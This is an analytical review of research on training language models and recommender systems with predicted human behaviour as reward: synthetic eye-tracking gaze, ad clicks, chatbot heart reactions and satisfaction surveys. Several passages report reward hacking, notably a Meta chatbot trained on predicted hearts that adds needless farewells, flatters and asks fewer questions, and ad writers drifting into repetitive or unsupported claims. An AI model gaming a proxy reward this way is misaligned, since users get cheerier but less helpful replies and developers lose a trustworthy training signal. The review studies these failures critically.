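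Lopez-Cardona and colleagues did not record anyone's eye movements for these experiments. The predicted gaze is computed from text the reward model already has, so it contains no information about how anyone reacted to a particular answer. It can still help by presenting properties of the text, such as which words are long or rare, in a form that would be hard to learn from about 6,000 training pairs. A comparison with text alone cannot show whether an improvement comes from these properties or from something specific to gaze. Testing that would require giving the same network word length and frequency, or reading times shuffled between words. When Huang and colleagues made a similar substitution in a language model, word frequency worked slightly better than predicted reading times.

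Lee and colleagues extended GazeReward in 2026. During a fixation, people take in information from a region around the word, called the perceptual span. In English it reaches about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the fixated point and 14 or 15 to the right. GazeReward assigns all of a word's reading time to that word, so Lee and colleagues spread it over the neighbours. Token i receives a share of token j's predicted time in proportion to

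exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

where σ, the width of the spread, has one value to the left and another to the right. The shares add up to one, which keeps the total reading time unchanged, and the reward model learns both widths during training.

With Llama 3 8B on OASST1, the average widths were 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. At those widths, about 19% of the predicted reading time for a token in the middle of an answer stays on that token, while 72% goes to the tokens after it and 9% to those before. Average accuracy over six training runs rose from 69.2% to 74.8%.

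The lopsided shape resembles human reading, but it contributed little to the gain. A symmetric spread with a single learned width reached 74.2%, and the difference between the two shapes is small compared with the variation between runs. On HelpSteer2, the learned spread even reached further to the left than to the right. The largest gain, from 65.7% to 74.2%, came on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from an AI model. Imitating human attention more closely is unlikely to explain better predictions of an AI model's preference labels. A simpler possibility is that spreading the predicted times averages out their noise. Lee and colleagues suggest this is why their results varied less between runs, and it might also explain some of the higher accuracy.

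Lee and colleagues use GazeReward as their baseline and report no model trained on text alone. Their repeat runs make the original gain look less certain. For Llama 3 8B with total reading time placed before the text, GazeReward reported 69.3% accuracy, a gain of 3.8 points over text alone, with a variation of 0.6 points over three runs. Lee and colleagues got almost the same average from six runs, but with a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

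### Dividing a reward among words

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it trains better chatbots, and GazeReward's evaluation did not include that training. In July 2025, Galliamov, Titov and Pershin ran reinforcement learning with a gaze-augmented reward model in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*. They also tried a second use of predicted gaze that leaves the reward model unchanged.

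That second method addresses the problem that a reward model gives one number for a whole answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long. The number does not indicate which words earned it. Galliamov and colleagues divide it according to predicted total reading time. If R is the reward for the answer and tᵢ the predicted time on token i, the token receives

rᵢ = R · exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

For a three-token answer with predicted times of 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 4%, 11% and 84%.

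The next table gives their results for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged over three runs. The final score is the improvement over the starting model, measured by a separate reward model not used in training.

| Method | Llama, steps needed | Llama, final score | Mistral, steps needed | Mistral, final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 41 | 1.09 | 53 | 1.21 |
| Reward model with predicted gaze | 28 | 1.19 | 29 | 1.10 |
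| Reward divided by predicted gaze | 22 | 1.22 | 31 | 1.16 |

Both methods reached their final level in roughly half to two thirds of the steps, and the final scores differ by no more than the variation between runs. Dividing the reward should not change the end point, because the shares always add up to R and an answer receives the same total as before. As long as training counts early and late rewards equally, errors in the predicted reading times can assign credit to the wrong words and slow learning, but they cannot make a bad answer outscore a good one. This makes dividing the reward one of the safer ways to use predicted human behaviour.

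However, the speed-up may have little to do with gaze. Galliamov and colleagues build on earlier work that divided rewards using the reward model's own attention weights, with no human data, and also found faster training. They report no results for a version that divides the reward evenly. The version they tested might be close to that, judging by the average predicted gaze they report for each part of speech, which ranges from 0.012 for the word *to* to 0.27 for verbs. If values on this scale enter the formula, a verb receives only about 1.3 times as much reward as *to*.

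The evaluation also used no human readers or judges. The separate reward model matches human preferences on 69% of pairs in one of the two datasets, so it could easily miss a modest change in quality.

### Measured and synthetic gaze on the same texts

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people reading pairs of answers from OASST1, whereas GazeReward had only predicted readers' gaze. For each of 30 prompts, each person read the prompt, then one answer, then the other, and chose between the answers. Three people worked on each group of prompts. The team then ran Li and Rudzicz's model, one of the two predictors in GazeReward, on the same answers.

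They compared three per-word averages between preferred and rejected answers, using the original dataset's labels. The table gives each effect size as the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In every comparison, rejected answers got longer or more numerous fixations. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Measure | Measured, all pairs | Synthetic, all pairs | Measured, annotators agreed | Synthetic, annotators agreed |
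|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 0.20* | 0.12* | 0.26* | 0.09 |
| First fixation duration | 0.18* | 0.22* | 0.20* | 0.19 |
| Number of fixations | 0.17* | 0.06 | 0.25* | 0.01 |

In the 107 pairs where all three annotators agreed, measured gaze significantly separated preferred from rejected answers on all three measures, while synthetic gaze did so on none. For first fixations, the synthetic effect was almost as large as the measured one and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Synthetic gaze clearly failed on total reading time and the number of fixations, both of which include rereading.

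This pattern fits the information available to the predictor. The first fixation on a word depends largely on the word itself, and a model can learn this relationship from any text. People reread when something is confusing or fails to answer the question. The predictor processed each answer without its prompt, so its predictions could not reflect whether the answer was relevant. Word length cannot explain the measured effect, because the preferred answers had longer words on average, which should have made them slower to read. But those answers were also much longer overall, and readers may have skimmed them.

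Even measured gaze is a weak guide to preference. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.26 means the rejected answer had the longer reading time per word in about 60% of pairs, compared with 54% for synthetic gaze. GazeReward gained several points from the same predictor on the same kind of conversation, which is possible because its reward model receives values for every token and can use patterns that disappear in an average. But those patterns may be unrelated to how people read when choosing an answer.

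Bondar and colleagues compared the two kinds of gaze as training signals. Their task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and they trained a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on 153 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. Thirty-eight people had read the sentences with an eye tracker, each seeing only one sentence of a pair. The gaze enters through an extra loss term:

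L = L_DPO + α · cos(h₁, h₀) · ‖g₁ − g₀‖

Here h₁ and h₀ are the model's internal vectors for the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and cos is close to 1 when they point in similar directions. The vectors g₁ and g₀ hold gaze measures from a reader of each sentence. Training pushes the model's vectors apart more strongly if people read the two sentences very differently.

The test included no gaze data and used sentences that were not in the training set. Some resembled the training sentences (in domain), and others came from different sources (out of domain). Scores are Matthews correlations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

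| Training | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | 0.473 | 0.428 |
| DPO, text only | 0.460 | 0.406 |
| Same loss without gaze | 0.471 | 0.452 |
| Human gaze, all features | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| Human gaze, counts only | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| Human gaze, all features, readers averaged | 0.490 | 0.455 |
| Human gaze, counts only, readers averaged | 0.472 | 0.436 |
| As above, plus synthetic gaze | 0.471 | 0.446 |

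Human gaze with all features gave the best result, and adding synthetic gaze did no better than the same loss with no gaze. Comparing these results makes synthetic gaze look worse than the experiment can establish. The synthetic data covered only 30 additional sentence pairs. The version with synthetic gaze also used only counts, such as the number of backward jumps, because Eyettention does not predict durations, and it averaged the gaze data across readers. Human gaze under these last two restrictions scored 0.472 and 0.436, so it had already lost its advantage before any synthetic data was added. Adding the synthetic pairs changed the scores by −0.001 and +0.010, and those pairs added new sentences as well as new gaze.

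Gaze enters this loss only as a single positive number, which sets how hard training pushes two vectors apart. Two people's gaze differs even on the same sentence, so pairing individual readers produces larger numbers than comparing averages does. Part of the gain from human gaze may therefore come from the stronger push, regardless of how people read the sentences. Training with a constant of the same average size, or with gaze shuffled between sentence pairs, would show whether it does.

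### Images and games

Researchers have been predicting where people look in images for longer than they have in text. The usual output for an image is a saliency map, which scores each point by how likely people are to look at it or how important they find it.

In *AGIL* (2018), short for attention-guided imitation learning, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues used such maps to train a network to play Atari games. They recorded where people looked while playing, using an eye tracker. One network learned to predict a gaze map for each frame. A second learned to predict the player's next action from the frame and a copy in which the map had dimmed everything the player would probably ignore. The second network predicted players' actions more accurately than one trained the same way without gaze, and scored higher when it played by itself.

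Predicted gaze can cover frames that recordings cannot. Once the network plays alone, its own moves determine which frames come next, and no person has looked at those frames. The readers in most of the language experiments had never seen the test texts either, but AGIL's gaze predictor learned from people doing the same task as the network. Players look at whatever matters for their next move, so the predicted gaze map can highlight a small object that the action network would otherwise need many examples to learn to detect.

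In *Teaching AI to Teach* (2023), Colton Crum and colleagues used maps of the image regions that people had marked as important to a decision, rather than gaze maps. The tasks were detecting computer-generated faces and fake irises. Marking every training image would have cost too much, so they trained a teacher model on the few marked images and used its saliency maps as labels for the rest. A student model trained on the enlarged set was more accurate than both models trained only on the human-marked images and models trained on all the images without maps.

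These two baselines rule out more explanations than most of the language studies do, because they show that neither the additional images nor the human maps alone fully explain the result. They do not show whether the teacher's maps resemble what people would have marked. A teacher's saliency map shows which regions influenced the teacher's decision, and that information can help a student even where a person would have marked other regions.

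### Measuring mouse and eye movements instead

A developer who doubts the predictions can record users directly, with equipment such as an ordinary computer's mouse and webcam. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) asked 59 paid online workers to question chatbots about topics of their choice. A website recorded the workers' mouse positions and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking, about ten times a second. In 695 cases the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

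Reward models that saw only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, whatever their size. A simpler statistical model that also received features of the recordings, such as how far down an answer someone had read and for how long, reached 64%. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the parts they later tested on. The model's accuracy was 61% with every feature included. Recordings still capture how a particular person behaved while reading particular answers, which no gaze predictor working from text can supply.

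Mouse features improved accuracy more than gaze features from the webcam. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 62.7% without gaze features and to 60.9% without mouse features. Long answers required scrolling, so mouse data showed how far people had read. Gaze mattered more for short answers, which people could read without touching the mouse.

Chang and colleagues then used the reward models' predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on text-based predictions raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions from mouse features raised it by 0.35. Adding gaze to the mouse features reduced the improvement to 0.19, although it had made the reward model more accurate. Higher accuracy on preference pairs therefore does not guarantee a better chatbot, and it is the only gain that GazeReward and its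 2026 extension report.

People judged the answers that one of the eight models gave to 30 prompts. They rated the answers 0.38 points higher after training with mouse and gaze features, and 0.41 points lower after training with text alone. The AI judge had given both versions an improvement of 0.47. Thirty prompts are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely, but the disagreement between the people and the AI judge is a reason to doubt results that rest only on a model's judgement, including the faster training that Galliamov and colleagues found.

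A reward model that takes mouse movements as input cannot score an answer until somebody has read it. Chang and colleagues avoided the problem by training on answers that the workers had already seen, but reinforcement learning would need users to read new answers in every round.

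## Predicted clicks and reactions as a reward

Clicks and emoji reactions are easier to collect than mouse or eye movements, because websites and chat apps already log them for millions of users. A reward model trained on these logs can score an advert or a reply before anyone has seen it. Several companies have used such models to train a text generator or filter its output, and then measured how their users responded, which most of the gaze studies did not do.

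### From a click log to a reward model

A click log records what a site showed, to whom, and whether that person clicked. The simplest way to train a model on it is pointwise prediction, in which the model receives one text and predicts its click-through rate. But clicks depend on more than the wording. Suppose 5% of viewers click on a concert advert with the text *Tickets on sale now*, and 1% click on a dentist's advert with the text *Book your check-up today*. A pointwise model can fit both figures by learning that *tickets* is a better word than *check-up*, which doesn't help the dentist write a better advert.

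One remedy is to give the model the other causes as inputs. *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search adverts, gives its click predictor information about the user and the advert along with the text. This works only for causes recorded in the log.

Pairwise comparison can deal with unrecorded causes too. Write the log-odds of a click as c + s(x), where s(x) is the contribution of the text and c covers everything else, such as the product, the picture and the audience. Two texts for the same advert share the same c, so subtracting leaves only s(x₁) − s(x₂). The reward model learns which of the two texts had the higher click-through rate, using the same formula (known as the Bradley–Terry model) as reward models for chatbots. For each pair, training reduces

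loss = −log σ(f(x₁) − f(x₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and x₁ is the text with the higher rate. The loss is 0.31 if x₁ leads by one point, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if x₁ trails by one point. Since only the difference counts, the model gains nothing by learning that people like concerts.

The cancellation depends on both texts reaching similar people. Random assignment ensures this, apart from chance. If the delivery system instead learns which viewers respond to which text, one text may get a higher rate because its viewers were more willing to click. Chance can also put the worse text ahead. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 views, this will happen about 36% of the time.

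Reactions to chatbot replies are harder to learn from than clicks on adverts. A site can show the same advert thousands of times and compute its click rate, but a chatbot writes each reply for one person, who either reacts or doesn't. Developers usually have no second reply to compare it with, so they use pointwise prediction, which means predicting the reaction to each reply on its own.

Reactions are also rare. If one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, a model that always predicts "no heart" is right 99.9% of the time and has learned nothing. Developers therefore raise the share of positive examples in the training data. The ranking of replies stays the same, but the model's score is no longer the probability of a heart. Raising the share from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by 111, so a reply with a true chance of 0.1% gets a score of 10%, and a score of 50% corresponds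 to a true chance of 0.9%. Rebalancing also doesn't help with the replies that got no heart, which include many that users liked without reacting.

### Meta's ad-writing model

Researchers have trained ad-writing models on predicted clicks since at least 2019. Hughes, Chang and Zhang, whom Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang (2023) call pioneers in *Natural Language Generation for Advertising*, used the output of a click predictor as the reward. In 2021, Wang and colleagues had to penalise tempting phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" because their system otherwise made many more claims that the advertiser's own page did not support. Developers still use predicted clicks as a reward. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a reward based on the increase in clicks forecast by fixed click predictors, and the reward in *RELATE* (2026) combines conversion rate (purchases or other completed actions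 per view) with the quality and diversity of the text.

Meta tested the idea on Facebook with a model called AdLlama, described in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). An advertiser types a text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can edit or ignore them before choosing up to five texts to run.

The click data came from an older tool that lets advertisers run several texts of their own for one advert, with the same picture, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 views each, and built about 7 million pairs in which only the main text differed. The tool adjusts delivery to find the most effective text, so the two texts in a pair may not have reached exactly the same people. Jiang and colleagues also tried a pointwise model, which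 predicts the click rate of a single text, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. Ranking them correctly matters more than predicting the exact rate when training a model to write adverts.

The pairwise model picked the text with the higher click-through rate in about 57% of unseen pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Some of its errors are unavoidable, because chance can determine which of two nearly equal texts gets the higher rate. It is still a weak predictor and can improve a writer only if its errors largely cancel out over many texts.

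Meta's existing ad writer was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate adverts written by contractors and by a larger language model. Jiang and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also penalised the number of tokens, because the model tended to write overlong adverts.

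These penalties did not prevent over-optimisation. The predicted score kept rising, but after a certain number of steps the adverts became repetitive or drifted off the subject. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose among versions saved during training, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on a different part of the data. The second model can expose errors that the first learned from its particular sample. It is less likely to expose a misleading pattern that runs through the whole click log, because it would have learned the same pattern.

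### Ten weeks on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta ran an A/B test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got the imitation model it was trained from. AdLlama raised click-through rate by 6.7% (95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%, p = 0.0296), from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, after adjustment for the advertisers' earlier results and other characteristics. Without adjustment, total clicks divided by total views was 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a difference of 13%. Jiang and colleagues found no change in the number of views, so the improvement came from additional clicks.

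This is good evidence that the last stage of training helped, but weaker evidence that the click data was the reason, because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all. A reward for clear, well-written adverts might have produced part of the same gain, but the experiment didn't test one.

Advertisers also chose which texts ran, so they could discard a repetitive or irrelevant suggestion before any Facebook user saw it. Those with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations (an average of 19.9, compared with 16.8) but no more adverts. More variations give Facebook's delivery system more texts to choose from, which could raise click-through rate even if the average AdLlama text were no better. The 6.7% is therefore the effect of giving advertisers a different tool, and the effect of the wording alone could be larger or smaller.

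Clicks were themselves a substitute for conversions, such as purchases, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the true goal. Conversions are so sparse that their rate is too noisy to train on.

### A chatbot rewarded for hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of replies get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over other signals because their meaning is clear and because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

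The training data consisted of a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply. About 1,000 replies would have had hearts at the natural rate, but Han and colleagues raised the number to 100,000, or 10%. They tested the model on 5,000 later conversations, and it scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time. But the two replies come from different conversations, so a model can do well on this test by recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts, even if it cannot tell which of two replies to the same message they would prefer.

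Han and colleagues ran a separate experiment on that problem. They took a public set of reply pairs in which annotators had marked the better reply, discarded one reply from each pair at random, and trained a pointwise model on the rest. Its accuracy at ranking pairs was only 3% below that of a model trained on complete pairs. However, discarding replies at random removed the main difficulty, because each prompt was equally likely to keep its better or its worse reply, and so the prompt alone could not be used to predict the label. In real logs, many features of the conversation help predict whether the user will react with a heart.

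Past A/B tests provided stronger support. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot, none optimised directly for hearts, and computed each version's average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had measured in the live tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the predictor was clearly useful for comparing ordinary updates. A version trained to raise the score is a harder test, because training can favour replies that the predictor scores too highly.

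For that test, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No heart reward | Moderate | Aggressive |
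|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in measured heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted helpfulness | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The number of hearts people gave per million prompts rose from about 1,000 to 1,097 with the moderate version (p = 0.034) and 1,280 with the aggressive one. These figures are less certain than the reported statistics imply, because the analysis treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many. The predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, more than the measured rates. The comparison is rough, since the scores come from rebalanced data and a fixed set of prompts, but it suggests that part of the predicted improvement did not appear in users'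 actual behaviour.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. They did not measure helpfulness directly but used scores from another reward model. Only differences between such scores are meaningful, so the percentages are hard to interpret. The aggressive version scored 0.25 points lower than the original chatbot, which means that, by that model's estimate, annotators would prefer the original's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure is 52%.

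The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues had expected training to affect mainly tone, because the predictor was poor at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

### Why farewells earned reward

The aggressive version also learned to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it replied with a farewell each time. The moderate version did not repeat itself like this, but it once answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on predicted hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

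In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation, which is also when a chatbot says goodbye. A conversation that had gone well could therefore produce both the heart and the farewell, without the farewell causing the heart. The log doesn't show whether farewells led users to give hearts, because nobody had chosen at random which replies would include a farewell.

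A farewell helps predict hearts in the log whether or not it causes them. Causation matters once the predictor supplies the reward, because the trained model can add a farewell to any reply but cannot improve the conversation before it. This is the same confounding as in the concert and dentist example. Pairs of replies to the same message, one with a farewell and one without, would have removed it.

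The predictor received the earlier conversation as input, so in principle it could have learned that a farewell goes with heart reactions only at the end of a conversation. But chatbots rarely say goodbye to someone who has just said hello, so the training data probably contained few such cases.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in thumbs-up reactions to the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also tended to skip the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. The team concluded that predictors of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept two, which predicted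 thumbs-ups and whether the user would continue the conversation, to help choose replies for the model to imitate.

### Choosing notifications by predicted clicks

A reward model can also choose among finished texts without training the model that writes them. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does this for the notifications that invite people to watch a video. *PushGen* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which a language model writes several notifications in different styles, such as suspenseful or practical, and a reward model picks the one likely to get the most clicks.

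Bie and colleagues found it unsuitable to predict clicks for each notification separately, because clicks also depend on the video's quality and its creator's popularity. They instead trained a model to compare two notifications for the same video, using data Kuaishou collected by sending different notifications to small shares of its users. The model picked the notification with the higher click-through rate in about 74% of test pairs. Its accuracy ranged from 70% for pairs with the most similar click-through rates to 79% for pairs with the most different rates.

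The larger of two reward models was slightly more accurate, at 73.8% compared with 73.6%, but the smaller one gained more clicks. The click comparison used pairs of notifications for the same videos, sent to groups of similar size, and added up the clicks that each model's choices gained over the existing texts. Perfect choices would have gained 14,463 clicks. The smaller model came closer to that total, and Kuaishou adopted it. The two measures can rank the models differently because accuracy counts every pair equally, whereas a wrong choice loses more clicks when the notification goes to many people and one text is much better than the other. The 0.2-point difference in accuracy may also be due to chance.

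Bie and colleagues also explored reinforcement learning but held off on using it. People are much more likely to click on a notification that mentions a celebrity or a specific number. A writer trained on predicted clicks would learn to add names and numbers whether or not they appear in the video, whereas a selector can only favour texts the writer has already produced.

In the live test, click-through rate rose by 14.1% on the notifications the new system replaced, and by 4.0% across all notifications for this type of video, including human-written ones. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026), a review of such systems, attributes the 14.1% gain to a relatively undeveloped starting point, and contrasts it with a 1.8% gain at the delivery company DoorDash, which had already heavily optimised its notifications.

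### Learning from measured clicks

An online shop can train on measured clicks, without a click predictor, if it shows enough texts to enough people. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this for product titles on an Alibaba shopping platform. They generated five titles for each of 200,000 products and showed them alongside the human-written titles to 5% of visitors for two weeks. Whenever a generated title got a higher click-through rate than the human one, they used the two as a training pair for direct preference optimisation. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar move from a reward model to measured feedback in video recommendation.

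Measured clicks are noisy, even though they have no prediction error. When a product gets fewer than 100 views, one extra click can decide which title wins. Chen and colleagues trained separate models on products with different numbers of views and tested all of them on pairs with many views. The models ranked 52.3% of pairs correctly after training on products with at most 100 views, 54.9% with 101 to 500, and 57.6% with more than 500.

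To reduce the noise, they showed the same titles to another group of visitors under identical conditions. A pair got full weight in training if the same title won in both groups, and half weight otherwise. Pairs with a larger difference in click-through rate also got more weight. The table shows how the resulting titles compared with human-written ones in a new two-week test on a million other products.

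| Method | Share of titles that beat the human one | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no training on clicks | 41.0% | −9.8% |
| Imitating a successful title for a similar product | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the best title for each product | 52.3% | +0.9% |
| Preference training, equal weights | 56.0% | +3.5% |
| Preference training, weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.8% |

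Unlike Meta's advertising test, this one compared several ways of using the same click data. The generated titles were better than the human-written ones only when the model learned from clicks, and giving less weight to doubtful pairs helped further. When Alibaba used the method for all visitors, the gain was 1.1%, less than a quarter of the gain in the test. Chen and colleagues had to show shoppers a million generated titles to get their training data, and the click-through rate for those titles was 0.5% below that of the human-written ones.

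### Real gains and learned quirks

The predictors may have captured something real about people. The behaviour that each reward model predicted increased in live tests, and the heart model's learned preference for "bye" can explain little of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing the word rose by about two percentage points. If those additional replies earned hearts at twice the average rate, as in the training data, they would have raised the heart rate by about 2%, compared with the measured 28%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, most likely the warmer tone.

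The other reading is that each system improved only as long as its developers limited the optimisation. Jiang and colleagues picked a version of AdLlama that still wrote sensible adverts, and Kuaishou did not train its writer on the score at all. Nie and colleagues describe a case in which the limits failed. Their reward model, which had learned mainly from annotators' preferences, rated the twelfth version of Meta's characters above the previous one on 70.7% of user prompts, whereas successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. That version also used far more emojis than most others. The team now aims to keep the share of prompts on which a new version is preferred below 65%.

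Both readings fit the evidence, because a predictor can be right about the general direction and wrong about particular features. Meta's data on heart reactions show only some of the signs of over-optimisation. The aggressive version gained more hearts than the moderate one, but it was also the one that said goodbye repeatedly. The chatbot could therefore have received more hearts and still have become worse in ways that heart reactions do not measure.

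Predicting several behaviours at once can reveal such damage. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 39 signals for Ash, a mental health chatbot, including whether users will agree, complain, gain an insight or return within a week. In conversations with simulated users, rewarding agreement alone raised the predicted chance of return almost as much as rewarding a combination of 26 signals. But the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and mentioned distress less often, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign that they confided less, not that they felt better. Rewarding longer messages produced more distress and rumination.

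Zhu and colleagues tested only the combined reward on real people, because they considered the other rewards too risky for vulnerable users. Over three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group, the model trained on this reward raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points compared with the existing chatbot. Users also expressed more insight and positive emotion. The deployed model had learned from pairs of its own replies ranked by the predictor. When they instead ran reinforcement learning on the same combined score, again with simulated users, the average reply grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and users disengaged more often, although the score penalised disengagement.

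## Predicted satisfaction as a reward

A company can log clicks and heart reactions without asking users anything, but to learn whether they were satisfied it has to ask, and most don't answer. Kuaishou shows a survey question on about 0.5% of video views, and users answer fewer than 2% of those questions (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so a predictor has to estimate satisfaction for the rest.

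The people who answer also differ from those who don't. Let A = 1 if a person answers the survey and A = 0 if not, and let H be the answer that person gives or would have given. A predictor trained on surveys learns the average among people who answer. That average differs from h(x), the average over everyone, by

E[H | A = 1] − h(x) = P(A = 0) · (E[H | A = 1] − E[H | A = 0])

If 2% of people answer, P(A = 0) is 0.98, so the predictor is biased by nearly the whole difference between people who answer and people who don't. This happens even if it predicts survey answers perfectly, and collecting more answers at the same response rate doesn't reduce the bias.

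Finally, surveys measure how satisfied people are, and people can be satisfied with something that is false or bad for them. In explaining how its recommendations work, YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The company does not want to recommend those videos, however accurately it can predict their ratings.

### A formula for satisfaction

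ELVIS, a system that read people their email over the phone, was one of the first to learn from predicted satisfaction. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (Walker, 2000) describes how it learned to choose between ways of running a call. ELVIS could lead callers step by step or let them say what they wanted. It also had three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of reading out several matching messages.

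In the first stage, ELVIS chose among these options at random. Seventy-three people made three calls each, with tasks such as finding the time and place of a meeting in a message from Kim. After each call they filled in a survey on points such as how easy the system was to understand, whether it had understood them, and whether they would use it regularly. Their answers added up to a satisfaction score between 8 and 40.

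Walker then fitted a linear regression that predicts this score from measures of the call:

satisfaction = 0.27 · completion + 0.54 · recognition − 0.09 · interruptions + 0.15 · rejections

Completion is whether callers said they had finished the task. Recognition is how much of their speech the system understood correctly. Interruptions are the share of turns in which the caller talked over ELVIS, and rejections are the share in which ELVIS said it had not understood. All the measures are in standard deviations, so their weights are comparable, and recognition has twice the weight of completion. The formula explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and 38% on calls not used to fit it.

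The weight on rejections is positive, so the formula predicts higher satisfaction when ELVIS more often says that it has not understood. Callers may prefer this to a system that acts on a wrong guess. But the positive sign may be misleading, because the recognition score also takes rejections into account, and a regression can give the wrong sign to one of two overlapping measures. In a reward, the positive weight would encourage a system to reject more of what people say. ELVIS could not exploit this directly, because it could not choose when to reject.

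The formula's output became the reward at the end of each call. To find out how good an earlier choice was, the learning algorithm worked backwards. The value of an action is the average value of the states it leads to, assuming that the system makes the best choice in each of them:

U(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max U(a′, s′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is a possible next state and a′ is an action available in s′. Walker estimated the probabilities from the recorded calls. Because there were only 18 states, the method could compare more than a million policies using 219 calls. The resulting policy was to lead callers step by step, and to summarise the matching messages before starting to read the first one.

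Walker had a measured satisfaction score for each of these calls but still trained on the predicted score. One reason was that satisfaction alone does not show whether the system helped the caller complete the task. Prediction also removes some of the noise from some callers rating more generously than others. The drawback is that a choice can affect the reward only through the four measures in the formula. If callers had liked one style of summary simply because it was pleasant to listen to, the predicted score would not have reflected that.

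Six new people then made 18 calls to a version of ELVIS that always used the learned choices. Their average satisfaction was 31.7, compared with 27.5 in the training calls (p = 0.047). The test had no control group of new callers using the old version, and six people could easily give higher ratings than average by chance.

The formula also does not explain the increase. Reported completion rose from 85% to 94%, but recognition was almost unchanged (0.82 before and 0.81 after) and callers interrupted more often. From these averages, the formula would predict a rise of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far smaller than the actual rise of 4.2 points on a scale 32 points wide. The new callers were more satisfied mostly for reasons that the reward did not include.

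### Using one estimator in many systems

ELVIS's formula needed callers to say whether they had completed the task, which users of a real service often won't do. Later researchers replaced callers' ratings with those of trained observers. Three experts read recorded dialogues from Let's Go, a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh, and rated the quality of the interaction from 1 to 5 after each turn. The median of the three ratings became the label. Experts agree with each other more than users do, which makes their ratings easier to predict. However, the measured behaviour is now an observer's judgement of the call instead of the caller's own opinion.

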